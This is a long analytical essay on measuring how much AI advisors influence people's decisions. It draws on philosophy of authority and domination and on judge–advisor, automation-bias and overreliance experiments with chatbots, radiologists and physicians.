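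Stephen Darwall objects that the normal justification thesis gives authority to people who don't have it. His example is a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her investment instructions. It seems absurd that the client must answer to the adviser for ignoring them. Likewise, Lena would not wrong her AI assistant, or anyone else, by paying less toward her mortgage than it recommended. Raz's supporters can say that the adviser's recommendations are conditional and apply only if the client wants to pursue those financial goods. The part of Raz's theory that is useful for advice is the claim that letting someone else's answer replace one's own reasoning can be rational, even without a duty to obey.

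Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alf, whom government psychologists could direct to better friendships than he would choose himself. He should still choose his own friends, and the same may be true of choosing a present for his parents. In these cases, good results don't justify deferring. It would be a bad sign if an AI accounted for 98 per cent of Alf's choice of friends, even if the friends were excellent, but not if it accounted for 98 per cent of his choice of malaria tablet. The hard cases are in between. Lena's mortgage is partly a calculation and partly a decision about how much risk she wants to live with, and she might reasonably defer on the calculation but not on the risk.

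### Why experts account for so much of what people believe

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that we always depend on experts, which suggests that Raz's argument covers more than special occasions such as a visit to the chemist. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he has not gathered the evidence for either and could not follow the mathematics of the second. Each belief can still be rational if he has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it.

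Even experts are in this position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different regions then analysed the results to find and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that anyone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

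If he is right, near-total shares are extremely common among people whose autonomy nobody doubts, so the share would be a poor marker of lost autonomy. A threshold of 90 per cent, for example, would flag a person whenever they believed an astronomer.

Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. He thinks such objections matter more when they come from a layperson than from another expert, because experts can test each other's arguments and will catch a dishonest colleague, while someone who can't follow the argument has to look at who is making it. It is therefore important for Maya to ask whether the pharmacist earns a commission on the second tablet, and it would be just as important to ask this about an AI. She can also consult a second expert, though as Hardwig points out, she would then be relying on both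 of them.

Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's theory to belief. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, summarised in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014), she argues that relying on authority is compatible with autonomy and even follows from it. A person who reflects conscientiously will sometimes judge that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out herself. She should then let the other person's belief replace her other reasons. Zagzebski's second justification is that the borrowed belief is more likely to survive the deferring person's own later conscientious reflection than one she formed unaided.

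Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A thermometer may account for everything someone believes about the temperature of her bath, and nobody would call that a threat to her autonomy. Zagzebski's argument would presumably extend to an AI that was reliable on the question at hand. But a person can ask a chatbot about nearly anything, not just temperature, so she has to judge its reliability again for each kind of question.

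Pre-emption is controversial for beliefs. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. An invented case shows one difficulty. A junior doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time reaches a yes-or-no diagnosis, then learns that a senior colleague, who is right 85 per cent of the time, has independently reached the same one. Together, their opinions make the diagnosis about 96 per cent likely. If the colleague's opinion replaced the junior doctor's own reasons, she should be only 85 per cent confident. Other philosophers therefore hold that an expert's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. The two views imply different ideal shares for the same advice, so there is no single correct share even for a person who reasons perfectly.

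### Deferring on moral questions

Many philosophers who are happy to defer to a pharmacist about medicine are uneasy about *moral deference*, which is accepting someone else's verdict about right and wrong without seeing the reasons for it. Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant whether it would be wrong to move her mother, who has dementia, into a care home against her mother's wishes. The assistant says yes, and Maya drops the plan. If someone asks her why the move would be wrong, she can only say that the assistant told her so. Most people would find this stranger than taking tablets on a pharmacist's word.

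One explanation, which Alison Hills defends in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that moral decisions call for understanding as well as correct answers. A person with moral understanding can explain why an act is wrong and work out what to do when circumstances change. If Maya's mother gets sicker next year, Maya won't know whether the verdict still holds. She also can't keep her mother at home for the reasons that make it right, because she doesn't know what they are. Wolff's contrast between the mathematician and the explorer rests on a similar idea.

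On the other side, David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can be unfair to other people. If Maya knows that someone else is less likely to get the question wrong, relying on her own judgement increases the risk that she wrongs her mother. It would be self-indulgent to make her mother bear that risk for the satisfaction of working it out herself. This argument is strong where a reliable moral advisor exists and Maya can recognise one, but recognising one is hard. People can judge doctors to some extent by whether their patients recover, but they have no comparable way to tell who is good at moral questions.

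Zagzebski, who also defends moral authority, discusses a version of this worry from John Cottingham. He points out that our moral views come from historical accidents, and that the authorities we choose may share the same distortions. She accepts that the danger is serious but thinks people can still recognise wisdom across the centuries, as they have with Socrates and the Buddha. Such recognition is slow and depends on many generations of readers who disagree with one another, and no chatbot has had that kind of scrutiny.

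Asking for reasons would resolve much of the difficulty. If the assistant explained that a move might frighten Maya's mother and that a carer at home could meet the same needs, Maya could judge those claims and might come to understand the issue. But the assistant's share of the causes of her decision could be the same, because it supplied both the argument and the conclusion.

### Power that nobody uses

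Deference can work well even when the person giving directions has no right to give them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Thomas Christiano in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would do the job worse than anyone else and so slow down production. George acts better on his own reasons by following Nazi orders, but it seems perverse to conclude that the Nazis have legitimate authority over him. Nathan Adams suggests adding two requirements to Raz's theory: an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others.

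Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom goes further and makes power the main issue. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because he lives under *domination*, which means being exposed to another person's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it. Interference includes manipulation, such as deceiving people or fixing which options they consider, but not honest advice.

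Pettit accepts some kinds of power over a person. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines giving a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend can then refuse him a drink tonight but does not dominate him, because Pettit set the terms and can end them. Maya's arrangement with the pharmacist is similar, even if his share of her choice is 98 per cent. She can stop consulting him whenever she likes. He could deceive her once, but he could not count on getting away with it, because the leaflet in the box lists dangerous combinations, another pharmacist works across the road, and he could lose his licence for lying to her.

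Hannah's situation is the reverse. She has used one AI assistant for six years. It stores her medical records and accounts, selects most of the news she reads, and doesn't let her move any of this elsewhere. The company behind it can change what it recommends without telling her, and no regulator checks. This spring she chooses a school for her son. The assistant gives her an accurate list, and she picks the school her sister recommends, so the assistant's share is perhaps 5 per cent. The company could have left that school off the list, or filled her news with stories about bullying there, but it had no reason to. She is still in the company's power, even though the assistant had little influence on this decision.

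Domination can also change while the share stays the same. Suppose the company starts letting customers take their records to a competitor, and an independent auditor starts publishing every change to the assistant's recommendations. Hannah might choose the same school for the same reasons, and the assistant's share would still be 5 per cent, but the company would have much less power over her.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that an unused power matters only so far as someone is likely to use it. If the company almost certainly won't interfere with Hannah's choice of school, they would say, she has lost almost no freedom. Pettit replies that this would let a slave become freer by flattering his master, when he has only made his captivity more comfortable. For measurement, both sides need to know what the company could do to Hannah, which her past decisions don't show.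 Carter and Kramer also need the probability that it will do so. The measure of an advisor's power in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* is a step toward finding out what the company could do.

### What to record beside the share

The *subject matter* of a decision affects whether a high share is worrying. An average across decisions about malaria tablets, friendships and care homes will mostly reflect how often a person asks about each. Within a single decision, it helps to separate factual questions from questions about what the person wants or owes to others. An assistant might account for nearly all of Lena's interest calculation and very little of her attitude to debt, and a combined figure would hide this difference.

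The *ability to check the advisor* has to cover both particular answers and the advisor's general record. Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises his theory on the basis of this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Checking is also difficult in practice. Maya can't test the pharmacist's knowledge of chemistry, but she can find out whether he has a licence and get a second opinion from someone trained separately. Checking one chatbot against another is much weaker if both run on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes. A researcher would therefore want to know which independent sources a person could reach and whether she could understand their answers.

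The *cost of leaving* includes money, time and anything else the person would lose by going elsewhere, such as six years of records or a skill they have let lapse. It can also include penalties for rejecting a single recommendation, such as those doctors face when they ignore NarxCare. Courts consider a related mixture of trust and dependence when they decide whether someone acted under undue influence. Asking users whether they feel free to leave isn't enough, because they may be wrong. Hannah, for example, has never tried to leave and may not know that she can't take her records with her.

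Checking and leaving are also each less useful without the other. If Hannah had no way to discover that her assistant had begun to mislead her, she would have no reason to switch, even if switching took only five minutes. She might also put up with slanted answers, despite detecting every one, if leaving meant losing her medical history. Most of these facts concern her standing arrangement with the assistant, so a researcher could record them before she made any decision.

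## Weight of advice: how far people move toward a recommendation

Psychologists measured the influence of advice long before ChatGPT, mostly with *judge–advisor experiments*. The "judge", the person who decides, first estimates a number on her own, such as the distance between two cities. The researchers then show her an advisor's estimate and invite her to revise hers, sometimes paying her for accuracy. The advisor may be another participant, an expert or an algorithm, and the judge usually never meets them.

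From these figures they calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Lena's weight of advice is (26 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.8, with amounts in thousands of pounds. It would have been 0 if she had stuck to £10,000 and 1 if she had paid the £30,000 the AI recommended.

The baseline here is Lena's own first figure, so nobody has to guess whether she would otherwise have searched the web or seen a financial adviser. But this assumes she would have stayed at £10,000 without the advice, and people sometimes change their minds just because someone asks them again. Accounting for this requires a group that gets no advice. Comparing first and final estimates does not show what people would have done without advice, as Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) acknowledge about their own experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*.

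The formula can also give misleading results when the advice is close to the first estimate. Suppose Lena had first leaned toward £29,000, then paid £27,000 because her boiler broke that afternoon. Her weight of advice would be (27 − 29) / (30 − 29) = −2, although the advice did not cause the change. Some researchers discard such cases or limit weights to between 0 and 1. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter, in *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*, prefer to estimate the weights by regression instead, because the ratio mixes what came from outside with the judge's own contribution.

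### What counts as a high weight

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 per cent of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice would be good. This description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight of advice. The age, gender and culture of the people receiving advice made no detectable difference.

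Even well-regarded advisors got slightly less than half the weight. Psychologists call this tendency to favor one's own estimate egocentric discounting, and it usually makes people less accurate. If two estimates are independent and equally good, it is best to average them, because their errors partly cancel. One explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's. If that is right, a chatbot that explains its estimate should get more weight than one that gives only a number.

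Lena's 0.8 is high by these standards, though some experiments come close. In one that Bailey and colleagues included, 113 students forecasting coffee sales moved 68 per cent of the way toward the advice. Most of the research predates modern chatbots, since the database search ended in February 2020.

A high weight can be sensible. In the model that Liu and Sinchaisri use, a person weighs each figure by how precise she thinks it is, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. If she thinks the advice is *r* times as precise as her own estimate, the weight on the advice is *r* / (1 + *r*). So if Lena thinks the AI's typical error is half the size of hers, *r* is 4 and the weight should be 0.8. If she thinks its typical error is twice the size of hers, the weight should be 0.2. Her actual weight of 0.8 might therefore reflect either a correct or a greatly inflated opinion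 of the assistant, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice can help distinguish the two.

This reasoning covers only the calculation in Lena's decision, because the AI can't be more precise than she is, in the same sense, about how much risk she wants to live with.

### Averages and the people behind them

A mean weight of 0.4 can average over different responses to advice, so people may not typically move two-fifths of the way. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge–advisor studies. In their model, the judge first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. Compromise was the most common response overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but responses varied a great deal between studies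 and individuals. In some studies, people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

The distribution of weights matters more than the mean when measuring dominance, because groups with the same mean can differ in how many people the advisor dominates. Suppose ten people have a mean weight of 0.4. If each moves 40 per cent of the way toward the advice, the advisor has most of the weight in nobody's decision. If four adopt the advice outright and six ignore it, the advisor has all the weight in four decisions and none in the rest.

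The same problem arises within one person's decisions over a year, so reporting how often people adopt the advice outright, and on which subjects, would be more informative than a single average.

### Whether people listen less to an AI

Early research on computer advice produced two findings that seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than from people. Both findings are now mainly of historical interest, because participants in those studies saw the output of forecasting algorithms, whereas people today can argue with a chatbot and may have used one for years.

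Later work suggests that people's preferences depend on the task. A meta-analysis described by MIT Sloan found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the answer needs to be personal. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

But a preference for human advisors may have little effect on how far people move toward an AI's advice once they have seen it. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, with a total of more than 1,250 participants. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional decision about investments on which they could win or lose real money, saw a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor, and could change the amount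 they invested.

In all three experiments, the AI's advice moved people about as much as the human's. In one of them, people who trusted AI less were keener to have a human advisor, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

Strong preferences may be an exception. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reported two experiments of the same kind, with 138 and 578 participants. The average weight of advice in the first was 0.43, and there was again no overall difference between human and AI. But people who strongly preferred one kind of advisor gave its advice more weight. The average preference was mild, at 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human, so this effect hardly changed the overall result.

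These results show that attitudes to AI are a poor substitute for measuring its influence, but not that an AI would influence the judge more than a person the judge knows. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes experiments in which people were more likely to follow investment advice from their romantic partner than from an AI alone, mainly because they felt that their partner cared about them. Lena's brother might have a similar advantage over a stranger.

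An AI that converses may also have more influence than one that only supplies a figure. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot steered people's choice between two funds significantly more than incentivised human advice did.

### Lena's two advisors

The formula for weight of advice handles one advisor, and Lena had two. To include her brother, we can treat her payment as a weighted average of her own first inclination, her brother's suggestion and the AI's, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1.

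In the original story, her brother suggests £12,000. Across the possible combinations, the AI's weight must be between 0.78 and 0.80 for the average to be £26,000. Her brother's figure is so low that only the AI's advice could have moved her that far.

Suppose instead that her brother had suggested £28,000. Lena's figure of £26,000 would then fit any AI weight from 0 to 0.8. She might have given the AI 0.8 and her own inclination 0.2, and ignored her brother. Or she might have ignored the AI and given her brother 0.89 and herself 0.11. This one decision isn't enough to tell whether the AI was dominant or irrelevant. The limitation matters because competent advisors often agree.

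The solution is to observe many decisions in which the advisors disagree by varying amounts. Liu and Sinchaisri did this with the City Manager Game, an online forecasting experiment that is the closest existing test of whether one source dominates others. The 69 participants played city managers as a university course assignment. In each round they read a card about a municipal problem, such as how many applications a grant programme would get, and made a forecast. They then saw advice and made a final forecast, which counted for 75 per cent of the round's score.

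Liu and Sinchaisri wrote all the recommended numbers in advance and presented them under three labels. "Enterprise AI" was supposedly the city's own decision-support system, "personal AI" an outside assistant, and the "human expert" a professional advisor. Scripting the advice let them control what each participant saw, but it meant that no one in the experiment talked to an AI.

In two of the rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AI sources. Liu and Sinchaisri pooled those 138 observations and found the weights that best reproduced the final forecasts: 0.35 for the participant's first forecast, 0.37 for enterprise AI and 0.28 for personal AI.

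They then divided the weight on personal AI by the weight on everything else to get an index of its relative influence:

0.28 / (0.35 + 0.37) = 0.39

The 95 per cent interval is 0.22 to 0.60, which corresponds to a weight on personal AI of 18 to 38 per cent.

An index above 1 would be a natural threshold for dominance, because the advisor would then have more weight than the person's own first view and all her other sources combined. Her final figure would be closer to the advisor's than to the average of everything else. Personal AI fell well short of this threshold, as did enterprise AI, which had an index of 0.59 on the same calculation.

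If the two systems count as one source, their combined weight is 0.65 and the index becomes 1.9. Participants had no reason to think the systems were related, but in real life a company's software and an employee's own assistant could easily run on the same model. An employee who consulted both would then get nearly two-thirds of her answer from one model while seeming to have balanced two advisors.

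Liu and Sinchaisri devised the index to work out how an advisor should adjust a recommendation when the person might also ask an AI that is wrong. In their model, the advisor can offset the AI's error by shifting the recommendation in the opposite direction. With the weights from the game, enterprise AI would need to shift its recommendation by about 0.75 units for every unit of personal AI's error (0.28 divided by 0.37). The higher the index, the larger the shift needed. If Lena gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and her brother 0.05, and the AI's figure was £10,000 too high, he would have to aim £160,000 too low to cancel the error. When the index is very high, other people can therefore hardly correct the AI's mistakes, even if the person listens to them.

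Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this correction on their participants. The average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### One dataset on both sides of the line

In other rounds, participants saw only one advisor. Liu and Sinchaisri summarised those rounds in two ways. The first method fits a single weight to all the observations together. The second calculates the weight of advice in each round, excluding rounds where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, then averages it for each participant and then across participants.

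| Advisor shown alone | Weight fitted to all rounds | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

All three advisors have more than half the weight under the first method, but none does under the second. Enterprise AI also drops from first to last, though the differences between advisors are too uncertain for the change in rank to mean much.

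The methods give different results because the fitted weight depends mainly on rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose a participant moves 80 units toward advice that is 100 units away, then doesn't move when the advice is 10 units away. Her individual weights of 0.8 and 0 average 0.4, but a single weight fitted to both rounds is 0.79. The average better summarizes a typical decision, while the fitted weight better describes what happens when the advisor and the person seriously disagree. Those disagreements are arguably more relevant to dominance, since an advisor who recommends nearly what someone already wanted can't change their decision much. Either measure is defensible, but a researcher who claims that an AI dominates people's decisions ought to report both.

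All these weights also measure only the effect of advice that people have already seen. In ten further rounds, participants who wanted personal AI's recommendation had to type a code within a few seconds. Participants got it in 51 per cent of rounds with a four-character code, and in 20 per cent with a ten-character code and the shortest time limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it, and three got it every time. If an AI has a weight of 0.28 when consulted and people consult it half the time, its average weight across all decisions is 0.14, but hardly anyone may be near that average. In the two rounds with a four-character code, 28 people never consulted personal AI, 29 consulted it twice and only 12 consulted it once.

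The City Manager Game is better evidence for the method than for the numbers. All participants did the tasks in the same order, so apparent differences between advisors may be due to differences between tasks. Participants also saw how accurate each forecast had been, which people rarely find out about decisions in their own lives. Grant applications don't involve the question of what kind of life someone wants. To test dominance in decisions like Lena's, researchers would need to repeat the design with live assistants, more rounds in which sources conflict, and choices that people care about.

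### Influence that people don't notice

Asking people what they would have decided without the AI would be much simpler. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested how well people can answer that question. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they gave each of 1,851 US residents one of two versions of the trolley problem. They asked either whether it is right to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, or whether it is right to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

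Before answering, participants read advice written by ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing the one person. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human-sounding "moral advisor". ChatGPT had produced both kinds of argument when the researchers reworded the same question, so participants were in effect getting advice at random.

The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. In the bridge dilemma, it reversed the majority view. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, while only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have.

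Many of the 80 per cent may really have been unmoved, so that figure doesn't prove they were mistaken. The judgments people thought they would have made without advice are better evidence. If people could discount the advice's influence, those judgments should have been the same whichever advice they had read. But people randomly assigned to read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to believe they would have favoured it anyway, so they had adopted the opinion they were given and mistaken it for their own.

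Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. They had presumably read most attentively, so the effect may be smaller among people who skim.

The experiment also differs from judge–advisor experiments because participants gave no answer before reading the advice. Krügel and colleagues compared groups that had read opposite advice, which measures influence on the group but does not show how much weight any individual gave the advice. However, their participants had no earlier answer to defend, whereas people who have just written down a figure may be reluctant to abandon it, so judge–advisor experiments could understate the influence of advice.

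The size of a shift also doesn't show whether people weighed the advisor's reasons. In a later experiment, Krügel and colleagues found that users accepted moral advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether it came from a chatbot or a moral advisor. They suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) similarly found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that good reasons made an LLM no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less so. At least on moral questions, then, people don't seem to give an advisor more weight when it explains itself. Much of the movement in these experiments looks like deference, and two people who gave the advice the same weight could have done very different amounts of thinking.

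### Decisions that don't start with a number

The formula needs numbers for the person's initial judgment, the advice and the final judgment, but many of the decisions people take to chatbots have none. If someone asks whether to leave her husband, researchers could have her rate how strongly she leans toward leaving, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. But if the AI replied with questions or a list of considerations, there would be no number for its advice, and the formula's denominator couldn't be calculated.

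Weight of advice also works poorly when a person has no first opinion. Maya had no idea which malaria tablet was safe with her heart medicine. If a researcher had made her guess before she spoke to the pharmacist, she might have named the third kind, and the experiment would have recorded her abandoning a view she never held. Rebholz and colleagues say their regression approach can estimate the influence of outside information without an independent first judgment, for instance when several people edit the same estimate in turn. But it estimates a person's weights from repeated decisions in which the information varies, and Maya chose her tablets only once.

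The most serious omission is influence that comes before the first estimate, because leaving it out can make a dominant advisor appear to have no influence. Suppose Lena's conversations with the assistant over the winter had moved her from £4,000 to £26,000. On the evening of the decision, she writes down £26,000 as her first estimate, reads the recommendation of £30,000 and still pays £26,000. Her weight of advice is 0, although the assistant is responsible for £22,000 of the payment.

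## Wrong advice: how often people follow an AI into error

Researchers plant mistakes in advice and count how often people repeat them. If a chatbot tells someone that 17 times 6 is 112 and she writes down 112, the chatbot almost certainly influenced her answer. If she had written down the correct answer, 102, after the chatbot gave it to her, she might have worked it out herself. Unlike weight of advice, this method works for answers that aren't numbers.

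Counting how often people follow wrong advice measures an AI's influence only if they would probably have been right on their own. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, although the right answer is 5p. If an AI also says 10p, a person who gives that answer might have given it anyway.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and discount the evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Lena would make one if her assistant told her that early repayment was free and she believed it despite having the lender's list of charges open in front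 of her. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Lena would make one if she missed the deadline for fixing her interest rate because the assistant never mentioned it. Errors of omission are harder to count, and the main experiments with chatbots have measured errors of commission.

### Counting 100 decisions

Suppose Priya, a loan officer, has to approve or reject 100 applications. For each one she writes down her own answer, sees an AI's recommendation and then decides. Her first answers are right 70 times and the AI is right 80 times.

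| Priya's first answer | AI's advice | Number of decisions | Final answer matches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions like these and the measures they used. The *agreement fraction* is the proportion of final decisions that match the AI's advice, which for Priya is 87 per cent. The *switch fraction* is the proportion of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Priya switched in 25 of 38, or 66 per cent. The AI changed a quarter of all her decisions, but someone who saw only the agreement fraction might conclude that it was making nearly all of them.

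*Overreliance* means following an advisor's output when it is wrong. Priya did this in 13 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 65 per cent, but in six of those she had already made the same mistake. In the other 14 cases she was initially right, and she switched to the AI's wrong answer in seven, or half. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides the same seven decisions by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18 per cent. Readers comparing overreliance across experiments therefore need to check each rate's denominator.

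*Appropriate reliance* means telling right advice from wrong advice and following only the right advice. Many recent experiments measure it with two ratios. One is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, which Priya did in 18 of 24 cases. The other is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice, which she did in 7 of 14. She ended up with 81 correct decisions. She would have had 80 if she had followed the AI every time without reading the applications, and 94 if she had always known whether to believe the AI or herself.

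Two of the 22 experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which comes from work by Cabitza and colleagues. This view counts the AI's influence whether it helps or harms, so the total includes both Priya's 18 corrections and her seven new mistakes. Of these measures, it is the closest to a causal share.

### Which designs support a causal claim

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered first and saw the advice afterwards. Researchers need the first answer to count switches, and so to separate Priya's seven new mistakes from the six she had already made. But this design, like weight of advice, assumes she would have kept her first answer if she had seen no advice.

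Answering first may also make people harder to mislead, so the standard way of measuring overreliance may reduce it. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among the techniques that have improved reliance, and one form of it is having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

Random assignment avoids this problem and works for both versions of the counterfactual test. Researchers can remove the advice by giving only some people access to an AI, or change it by varying whether the AI is right or wrong.

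### Pilots and radiologists

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do simulated flight tasks and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and did worse at monitoring than people who had only their instruments. They also followed its wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments contradicted the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

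*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

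These drops combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. For instance, if inexperienced radiologists working alone would have got 60 per cent of ratings right, about 40 of the 60 points would be harm and 20 would be benefit. The experiment shows that the suggestions strongly affected the ratings, but not how many ratings the radiologists would have got right without the wrong suggestions.

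### Doctors with flawed advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from following wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

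Physicians who got the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was larger still.

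The comparison group had correct advice, so this trial has the same limitation as the mammogram experiment. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closer to showing what its 46 physicians would have done alone, because it recorded their unaided answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent unaided to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been wrong switched to correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without such a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92 per cent when it did not.

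The participants themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so answers with good citations may have been more convincing in other ways. Still, the two changes are similar in size, at 43 and 57 points. Citations seem to have done more to make the physicians willing to follow the model in general than to help them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot mostly recommended what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes would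 look the same even if they had copied it.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as by using a calculator, but keeps thinking.

In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. This group consulted ChatGPT on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

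Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time, without saying that this figure covers only the puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, people consulted it and followed that answer about 42 per cent of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

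Even 42 per cent overstates the AI's effect, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, and people with access to a faulty AI got 31.5 per cent right. Access to wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, a third of the rate at which people followed it.

When the AI was right, people got 71.0 per cent of the puzzles right, 39.5 points more than when it was wrong. Chance determined whether the answer they could get from the AI was right or wrong, so that answer must have decided whether they were right on at least about 40 per cent of the puzzles. The AI's influence in this experiment is therefore 80, 42, 40 or 14 per cent, depending on the measure. The first two figures count how often people followed the AI. The other two measure the difference its wrong advice made, compared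 with right advice (40 per cent) and with no advice (14 per cent).

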